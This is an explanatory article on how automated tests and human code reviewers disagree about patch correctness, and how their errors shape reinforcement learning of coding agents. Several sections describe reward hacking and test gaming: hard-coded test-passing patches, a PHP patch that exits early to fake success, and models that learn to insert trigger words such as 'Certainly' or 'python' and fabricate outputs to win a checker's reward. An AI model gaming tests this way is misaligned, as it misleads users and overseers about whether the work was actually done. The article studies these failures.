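# When human approval and automated tests disagree about whether code is correct

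## What tests check, what reviewers check, and how they disagree

Programmers mainly judge a software change by running automated tests, which compare the program's behaviour with expected results, and by asking another person to read the change and approve or reject it. Most established projects do both. An experienced colleague may reject code that passes every test, and a sound fix may fail a test. These disagreements matter more now that AI developers train coding agents (language models that edit and run code on their own) on one verdict or the other, because training reinforces whatever earns a favourable verdict, including mistakes.

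### How a change enters a project

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in an issue, a short written request. A programmer writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, then merges the patch into the project, asks for revisions or rejects it.

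A unit test is a few lines of code that call one small part of a program and check the result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides any test into an input, the program under test, its output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. For example, if a leap-year function returns "false" for 1900, someone has to supply the fact that 1900 was not a leap year before the test can judge that answer. Continuous integration means rerunning such tests automatically whenever a programmer updates the code. Repositories often require these checks to pass and a reviewer to approve the change before anyone can merge it, as GitHub's *Deploying code* explains.

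Reviewers check different things. Google's guide for its own engineers, *What to look for in a code review*, puts the overall design first, followed by whether the change does what its developer intended and whether that intention is good for users. Google expects developers to have tested the change before review. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* adds naming, duplicated code, oversized classes, coding conventions and whether tests exist. Tests can't detect much of this. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if tests and reviewers never made mistakes, because a clumsy patch that works should pass its tests, but a reviewer may still be right to reject it.

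Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark for language models, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested behaviour, and usually many pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. A patch counts as a solution if all of these tests pass.

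In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened, the model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but none of the new tests (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). Tests that grade a patch but are withheld from its author are called hidden tests. The human-written fix that the project originally merged is called the gold patch. A maintainer approved the gold patch, but no maintainer reads the model's patch, and the evidence that it is correct can be weak. Only 40% of the original SWE-bench tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in most tasks a single test checks whether the model did what the issue asked.

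### Three meanings of "correct"

Calling a patch correct can mean that it passes the tests, that it does what the written issue says on every input the issue covers, or that it does what the requester wanted, which usually includes things the requester never wrote down.

Code can pass its tests without meeting the request because a finite test suite samples only part of the behaviour that a requirement covers, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. Running more tests does not by itself show that their expected results are right. Tests can also demand more than the request. Brand and Denain found a task whose issue complained about negative hours, while its tests also covered negative minutes. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive coding sessions, describes narrow checks that enforce incidental details of one implementation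 and broad checks that require behaviour nobody requested.

The gap between the written request and what the requester wants is harder to measure. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a typical case in which an agent follows its prompt, matches the local style and passes the tests. A subject-matter expert then recognises that the patch violates a business policy that was not recorded anywhere in the repository.

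Neither tests nor reviewers have direct access to what the requester wanted. A test contains only what its author put into it. A reviewer works from the issue, the code and a personal idea of how the project should behave. Engineers may differ in that idea, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses this point to argue against assuming a single ground truth. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, still defines one, as an imaginary oracle *G* that always gives the right answer, but concedes that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. It calls a real oracle *D* sound if *G* accepts everything *D* accepts, and complete if *D* accepts everything *G* accepts. An unsound test or reviewer therefore accepts some wrong patches (false positives), and an incomplete one rejects some correct patches (false negatives).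 In general, test oracles cannot be both sound and complete.

Barr and colleagues allow that a human oracle can be perfect in one philosophical case, where correctness simply is a human's assessment. That would help if the person who wanted the change always judged it, but the reviewer is often somebody else.

### Four combinations, with an example

A made-up function shows how the verdicts combine. It splits a restaurant bill, in cents, among a group, but it has a bug because the operator `//` divides and drops the remainder.

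```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The issue reads: "Splitting 1000 cents among 3 people gives 333 each, so one cent goes missing. The shares should add up to the bill." Two hidden tests grade the patch.

```python
def test_odd_cent():      # fail-to-pass
    assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]

def test_even_split():    # pass-to-pass
    assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
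```

Four programmers each replace the body of the function. (`divmod` returns the result of a division and its remainder.)

```python
# "Spread": one extra cent each, starting from the front of the list
share, left = divmod(total, people)
return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)

# "Lump": the first person pays everything left over
share, left = divmod(total, people)
return [share + left] + [share] * (people - 1)

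# "Reversed": one extra cent each, for people at the end of the list
share, left = divmod(total, people)
return [share] * (people - left) + [share + 1] * left

# "Round-up": everyone pays the rounded-up share
return [math.ceil(total / people)] * people
```

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | Spread: adds up, and shares differ by at most a cent | Lump: adds up, but can overcharge one person |
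| **Tests fail** | Reversed: as fair as Spread, in another order | Round-up: collects 1002 cents for a bill of 1000 |

The Lump patch passes both tests and meets the written request, since its shares always add up to the bill. A reviewer who tries a bill of 1100 cents for twelve people finds that the first person pays 99 cents and everyone else pays 91, and rejects the patch as unfair. The requester wanted a fair split, but the issue never mentioned fairness. A cruder patch could return `[334, 333, 333]` when the input is exactly 1000 and 3, leave the bug in place for all other inputs, and fall in the same cell of the table. The cruder patch is an example of test gaming, which means getting tests to pass without doing the task.

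The Reversed patch fails because `test_odd_cent` requires the shares to be in a particular order, which the issue doesn't specify. Real hidden tests do this kind of thing too. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, gives examples of tests that its reviewers marked as too specific. One requires the exact wording of an error message that the original pull request introduced. Another imports a helper function that the original author happened to write, so an equally correct fix without the helper fails.

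A patch can also be wrong when the tests and the reviewer both accept it. Suppose the restaurant has an unwritten rule that the host comes first in the list and pays the odd cents. Then, with the same code, tests and issue, Lump is the right patch and the reviewer's rejection of it is a false negative, while Spread is wrong even though it passed the tests and the reviewer approved it.

### Plausible patches before language models

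Incorrect patches that pass the tests were a problem for researchers well before language models wrote code. Automatic program repair systems of the early 2010s took a program with a failing test, generated many small edits, and kept any that made the whole test suite pass. GenProg, a prominent example, could copy a statement from elsewhere in the program, replace one statement with another, or delete one. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs.

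In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the patches from GenProg and two related systems, AE and RSRepair. They called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminated the defect.

| System | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
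|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

Of GenProg's 414 individual patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Faulty test machinery caused the drop from 414 to 110, and the drop from 110 to 5 had a separate cause. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked that the program exited without an error code but did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program and ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could interfere with the script testing it. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues reduce an accepted PHP patch to `main(){ exit(0); }`, a program that quits at once and signals success.

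Thin test suites allowed incorrect patches to count as "plausible". Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, the test that exposed a bug was the only one that used the affected feature, so removing the feature made the failure disappear. One patch for libtiff removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened a known security hole. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. The researchers also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 of the 105 defects, as many as AE and one more than GenProg.

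With repaired scripts and new tests that caught its earlier wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 more patches for two defects, all wrong. After two more tests were added, it produced none. The stronger tests eliminated the false positives, but the edits GenProg could make seldom included a correct patch. An earlier experiment had found that GenProg patches were at least as easy for developers to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any participant noticed the patches were wrong, though the experiment measured maintainability rather than correctness.

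A patch that only deletes code can be correct. Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, reproduce a Kali patch that disables one condition in a PHP string function. The developers' own fix removed the same condition. Ginelli and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it is identical to the human one or behaves the same way. Requiring identical code would be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code.

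The gap between plausible and correct patches also appeared beyond C programs and GenProg. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) examined 84 test-passing patches by hand and found 11 correct and 61 incorrect. The gap persists with language models. New tests in *SWE-Proof* (2026) rejected 26.8% of agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, counting as an error any divergence from the gold patch that a test could expose.

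### How a coding agent learns from a verdict

GenProg started afresh with every bug, whereas a language model trained with reinforcement learning carries over what earned a good verdict on earlier tasks. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, the score that training tries to raise. The training algorithm then makes attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and attempts like those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this group-relative method, and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's reward minus the group average.

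The simplest reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that when every attempt in a group passes, or every one fails, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave partial credit instead. The model made eight attempts at each repository task, and the reward for each attempt was the share of hidden fail-to-pass tests it passed, so passing 3 out of 12 gave a reward of 0.25. Breaking even one pass-to-pass test reduced the reward to zero. The model trained on 1,700 tasks, including a second group graded by hidden checks of the finished result, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. That benchmark is also scored with hidden tests, so the gain is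 direct evidence that the model passes more tests but only indirect evidence that it writes code a maintainer would want.

Large developers train models in the same way. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards from automatically generated unit tests, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 executable training environments built from real issues and pull requests.

If the four bill-splitting patches are treated as attempts in one group, the choice of judge changes which ones training favours. When the hidden tests determine the reward, Spread and Lump score 1, Reversed and Round-up score 0, and the average is 0.5. Training then favours the unfair Lump patch as strongly as Spread, and discourages the good Reversed patch as strongly as Round-up, which overcharges everybody. When the reviewer's approval determines the reward, training favours Spread and Reversed and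 discourages Lump and Round-up. That result depends on the reviewer having tried twelve people. A reviewer who checked only the example in the issue would have approved Lump as well.

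## How errors in a verdict affect inference and training

When a patch passes its tests but fails review, the probability that it is correct depends on how often the tests and the reviewer each accept incorrect code or reject correct code. What a model learns from many thousands of such verdicts depends on these error rates and on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Combining two fallible judges

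A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct patches that it accepts. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong patches that it accepts. Youden's J, a summary score that statisticians also apply to medical tests, is the first minus the second:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that tosses a coin or approves everything has a J of 0. J is negative if the judge is more likely to accept a wrong patch than a correct one.

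As an illustration, suppose half of all patches are correct. The tests accept 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones (J = 0.65), and a reviewer accepts 80% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones (J = 0.55). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among correct patches, and likewise among wrong ones, the reviewer is equally likely to accept a patch whether it passes or fails the tests. Of 1,000 correct patches, 950 pass the tests, and the reviewer rejects 20% of those, or 190. Of 1,000 wrong patches, 300 pass, and the reviewer rejects 75% of those, or 225. A patch that passes the tests but is rejected by the reviewer is therefore correct in 190 of 415 cases, or 46%.

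| Tests | Reviewer | Correct patches, of 1,000 | Wrong patches, of 1,000 | Chance that the patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Approves | 760 | 75 | 91% |
| Pass | Rejects | 190 | 225 | 46% |
| Fail | Approves | 40 | 175 | 19% |
| Fail | Rejects | 10 | 525 | 2% |

The two kinds of disagreement give different probabilities that a patch is correct because a test failure is stronger evidence of a wrong patch than a rejection is. A wrong patch is 14 times as likely as a correct one to fail these tests, but less than 4 times as likely to be rejected. The probabilities depend on these assumed rates and on the share of patches that are correct to begin with. If over-specific tests accepted only 60% of correct patches, a patch that failed them but was approved would be correct 65% of the time instead of 19%. With the original rates but 80% of patches correct, the two middle rows of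 the table become 77% and 48%.

If a project merges only patches that both judges accept, it merges 76% of correct patches and 7.5% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.685. That is slightly better than the tests alone. The project merges fewer wrong patches than it would using only the tests, but it also rejects a fifth of the correct patches that pass them. If it merges every patch that either judge accepts, it merges 99% of correct patches and 47.5% of wrong ones. The resulting J of 0.515 is lower than that of either judge alone.

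These gains shrink if the reviewer relies on the test result. Suppose the reviewer copies the tests' verdict for half of all patches and judges the other half as before. Requiring both verdicts now lets in 18.75% of wrong patches, two and a half times as many as before. Yet the reviewer's own J rises to 0.60, with 87.5% of correct patches and 27.5% of wrong ones accepted, because half of the verdicts are now copied from the tests, which are more accurate. A reviewer's accuracy measured in isolation can therefore go up while the reviewer adds less to the tests.

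Errors can also overlap without any copying, for example when the reviewer and whoever wrote the tests both forget the same edge case. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves only patches that also pass the tests, and still accepts 80% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones. Requiring both approval and a pass then gives the reviewer's own rates, which are worse on J than the tests alone. A patch that passes and is rejected would now be correct 75% of the time. Interpreting a disagreement therefore requires knowing how often both judges err on the same patches, as well as each judge's error rates.

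### What a group of attempts teaches

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that compares each attempt at a task with the others in its group, converts an attempt's reward *r* into an advantage *A*:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training encourages similar attempts when *A* is positive and discourages them when it is negative. In the bill-splitting example, the tests gave two patches a reward of 1 and two a reward of 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success has a large effect. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4.

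Groups with identical rewards are common, and the model learns nothing from them because every advantage is zero. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 maths problems from a small model and found identical rewards in roughly two thirds of the groups. Many of those problems may have been too hard or too easy for the model. But once a model has found a way to satisfy a judge every time, its rewards are also identical, all 1, and training on them stops improving the model whether or not its work is correct.

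### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the judge errs at random. A correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the average gap between them is J. If *p* is the probability that the model writes a wrong solution, its expected change over time is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong solutions die out. Below zero, they take over. At exactly zero the model drifts. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": noise slows learning down, so that a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps, but the model ends up in the same place. One exception is a task that the model never solves, where *p* is 1 and stays there under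 any judge.

They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A program ran the unit tests and flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
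| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal at zero is clear, but the claim about "fate" has less support because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The theory's long-run rates imply the opposite ordering, since convergence is faster when there are no false negatives, so the observed ordering may hold only early in training.

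Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found considerable tolerance for wrong verdicts in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which used an 8-billion-parameter model and short Python exercises. When they inverted all the test results in up to 20% of groups of attempts, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, and at 30% it was two points lower, though the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Inverting a whole group reverses all its advantages, and occasional reversals cancel out over many steps. Flipping the results of individual attempts at a 10% rate appeared to hurt more (a final score of 0.863, against 0.884 without noise), though that comparison is based on few runs.

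In both experiments a program drew the errors afresh each time, whereas a real test suite with a false-positive rate of 30% passes the same 30% of wrong patches every time and always rejects the rest. Plesner and colleagues say that their noise does not represent such persistent errors. Errors also recur within a group of answers to the same problem. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different answers to the same maths problem, so eight verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, although shared difficulty may account for part of the correlation.

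### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on features of the task or the attempt, such as a format or a keyword. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a checker that was otherwise exact. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check the answer, they could record the true reward of every attempt alongside the corrupted reward used in training. They trained each model for 500 steps, with four attempts at each sum, and then tested it on 500 new sums.

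| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
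| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right when sampled at the same temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are).

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained the formula marker, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic as usual. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo confused the language detector by adding repeated words to its answers, and both then improved. But if there is no way around the error, because a judge rejects every attempt at a whole class of tasks, the rewards for those tasks are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

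Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers within a margin of the true value, the models learned to give close answers, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Rewards were then all equal, so learning stalled. The same happened when opening an answer with "Certainly" guaranteed the reward. The model began its answers with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and continued with mostly sound working, but the reward did not push it to get better or worse at the sums.

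With "python", the model inserted the word and also began writing Python-like code, then made up the output because it could not run anything. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported about −33.05. At the start, ordinary attempts earned a reward perhaps one time in five, while attempts written as code always earned one. Training therefore favoured code until the model had almost stopped producing correct answers.

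J cannot predict this collapse. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so its TPR was always 1 and its J could never fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, the model should have learned or, at worst, stayed the same. The theory fails here because it assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded, whereas this checker always rewarded one particular kind of wrong answer.

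To find out why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage of attempts containing it when the exact checker scores them. It is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Frequency made a large difference. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and the second in 5.9%. The first run ended with 2% of answers correct and the second with 89%. Rewarding "reason step by" had taught the model to keep repeating its instructions, while the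 rarer phrase disappeared before training could amplify it.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues halved the margin of error the checker allowed, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the true value or only below it. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the one-sided margin pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates. Reliability also mattered, since the model did not exploit the undeserved reward for writing "python" when it came only half the time. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions did not exploit the reward either, because it never wrote the word during training and so never received the reward.

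### From sums to code

The arithmetic experiments show how a judge that makes few errors at the start can ruin a model. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The experiments cannot show how often this happens with code, because the researchers chose the triggers, each trigger worked on every task, and a sum has a single correct answer that a program can verify. Egashira and colleagues name code generation as a domain where the findings still need testing.

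Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment with naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises, using the original tests for reward in one set of runs and the extended tests in the other. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On unseen exercises, scored with the extended tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap.

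In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. On inspection, about half of these false positives had real bugs, and many of the others came from faults in the extended tests. Yet the share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This is probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one exercise. Forgetting an edge case in one function did not help on the next task, whereas writing "Certainly" was rewarded on every task.

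Some errors that code judges make carry over from task to task. For example, a confident explanation might make reviewers more lenient, and a model can attach one to good and bad patches alike. Other errors let a model replace the work itself, as the PHP patch in GenProg's results did by quitting at once and signalling success. An agent that can edit files and run commands has many more ways to do this than a model that writes a single function, and researchers have seen agents use them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also found audits of the tests that grade coding agents, but no studies of how errors in such tests affect an agent during training. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from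 the Qwen family, so the evidence for even their general conclusion is narrow.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose the tests in the earlier example, which accept 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, always give the same patch the same result. If half of a model's patches are correct, 62.5% pass, so its score overstates its ability by 12.5 points. If training then makes the model produce only patches that pass, in the same proportions as before, it scores 100%, and 76% of its patches are correct. The model has improved, but the overstatement has almost doubled, to 24 points. If the wrong patches that pass are also easier to write than correct ones, their share will grow, and the model's true performance may start to fall while its score stays at 100%.

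Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this problem a formal definition. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions, and a language model is one example. Let V₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under the measure used for training, and V₂(π) what it earns under the true goal. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

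V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the score but makes the result worse. The bill-splitting tests meet this condition. They give a score of 0 to the fair patch that put the extra cents at the end of the list, and a score of 1 to the less fair patch that charged them all to the first person.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the training reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher in training than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less under the true reward. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that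 cleans only the attic, with a 10% chance each day, averages 0.1 on both rewards, so it beats a robot that cleans only the kitchen every day on the training reward (0.1 to 0) but loses to it on the true reward (0.1 to 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

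Almost any real test suite or reviewer is therefore hackable in this sense. The definition is strict, because one possible harmful improvement in the score is enough, even if a given training run may never reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less demanding standard. The training measure must correlate with the true goal under a base policy, such as the model before training, which for a pass-or-fail verdict means a J above zero. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the measure then leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this standard the "python" run was reward hacking, since Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The "Certainly" run was not, because accuracy ended at 64.3%, far above where it began, though 21 points below what training with an accurate checker achieved.

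## Maintainers reviewing code that had passed its tests

The earlier examples used invented error rates. To measure how often tests and reviewers disagree on real projects, researchers can ask maintainers whether they would merge patches that have already passed the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published such a study in March 2026. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for how often they reject human patches that their projects had merged.

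### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them. By METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a separate check.

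METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, a random half of the human fixes for these tasks, mixed in with the agents' patches. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, since the gold patches were already part of their projects and AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

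The reviews differed from ordinary ones. Continuous integration could not run on the old copies of the repositories, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. That request favoured the agents, and so did removing leftover debugging files before review, which METR also did.

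Maintainers often saw the same issue several times, with a different model's patch each time. METR checked whether this made them stricter or more lenient and found no sign of either.

### How far merge rates fell below test scores

The maintainers accepted 68% of the gold patches, which were fixes that their own projects had once merged. They rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of gold patches at 80% or higher. METR infers that personal judgement plays a large part in whether a nearly mergeable patch is accepted.

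To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches maintainers accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. It counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment.

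Even when METR counted any patch rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, the unadjusted success rate from maintainers' reviews was 24 points below the test scores. The gap therefore does not depend on maintainers being fussy about final details.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time. Still, the two horizons differed widely for every model METR tested except the oldest, for which they were 4 minutes with tests and 2 minutes with maintainers.

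### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers rejected some patches for quality problems, such as verbose code or ignored project conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. They rejected others because they judged that the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs, which METR calls a core functionality failure, or that it broke something else in the project. If the maintainers were right, these patches were false positives of the tests. But the maintainers read the code without being able to run the project's checks, so some of these judgements may have been wrong.

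The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core functionality failures. Maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's patches, although many that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

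METR also looked for the opposite disagreement, where maintainers approve a patch that fails the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and approved a patch for only one issue. METR had not chosen these patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

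### Testing the 68% adjustment

Dividing by 68% gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. To see why, let *q* be the share of patches that deserve merging, *a* the rate at which maintainers accept those, and *b* the rate at which they accept the rest. The merge rate *m* that METR observes is then

m = aq + b(1 − q)

and solving for *q* gives

q = (m − b) / (a − b)

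The formula's denominator is the reviewers' J. METR's calculation is the case where *b*, the share of bad patches that maintainers accept, is zero. In METR's illustration, a model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. If maintainers also accept 20% of bad patches, the adjusted score falls to (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.68 − 0.20), or about 29%.

The same correction can be applied to METR's results. In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, so the relevant merge rate is the 39% of those patches that they accepted.

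| Bad patches that maintainers accept | Good patches, if they accept 34% overall | Good patches among those that passed the tests (39% accepted) | Gap between test score and share of tasks with a good patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (METR's assumption) | 50% | 58% | 24 points |
| 10% | 41% | 51% | 28 points |
| 20% | 29% | 41% | 34 points |
| 30% | 11% | 25% | 43 points |

At 20%, the gap is almost the same as METR's unadjusted gap of 35 points, because the bad patches that maintainers approve roughly offset the good ones they reject. The adjusted figure of 24 points is therefore at the low end, and the unadjusted figure could be closer to the truth even though it doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

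METR had no set of patches known to be bad, so it could not measure *b*. The nearest evidence comes from patches that had failed the tests, where maintainers approved a patch for 1 of 27 issues. If *b* were about 4%, the gap would grow by only one or two percentage points. But a bad patch that passes every test is probably harder to spot than one that fails, so *b* could be higher.

The value of *a* is also uncertain. With only 47 gold patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in METR's illustration between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that every gold patch deserved merging. If a tenth of them did not, and maintainers rejected all of those, *a* would be 76% and the adjusted score would fall from 50% to 45%. But maintainers may have been more willing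 to accept a gold patch they recognised, or harsher on a patch they suspected came from an AI. In either case, they would accept good agent patches less than 68% of the time, and the adjusted score would be too low.

A simpler reading of the 50% is that maintainers accept the model's patches half as often as the human ones, which avoids these difficulties. Read this way, the figure compares how the same reviewers judge the two groups, but it doesn't measure how many patches in either group are good.

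The formula also gives the probability that a patch is good when it has passed its tests but a maintainer rejects it. This is about 31% if maintainers never accept bad patches, and about 21% if they accept a fifth of bad patches. A rejection is evidence that a patch is bad, but on these figures a training process that treated every such rejection as proof would be wrong about at least a fifth of them.

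### Whether the gap is growing

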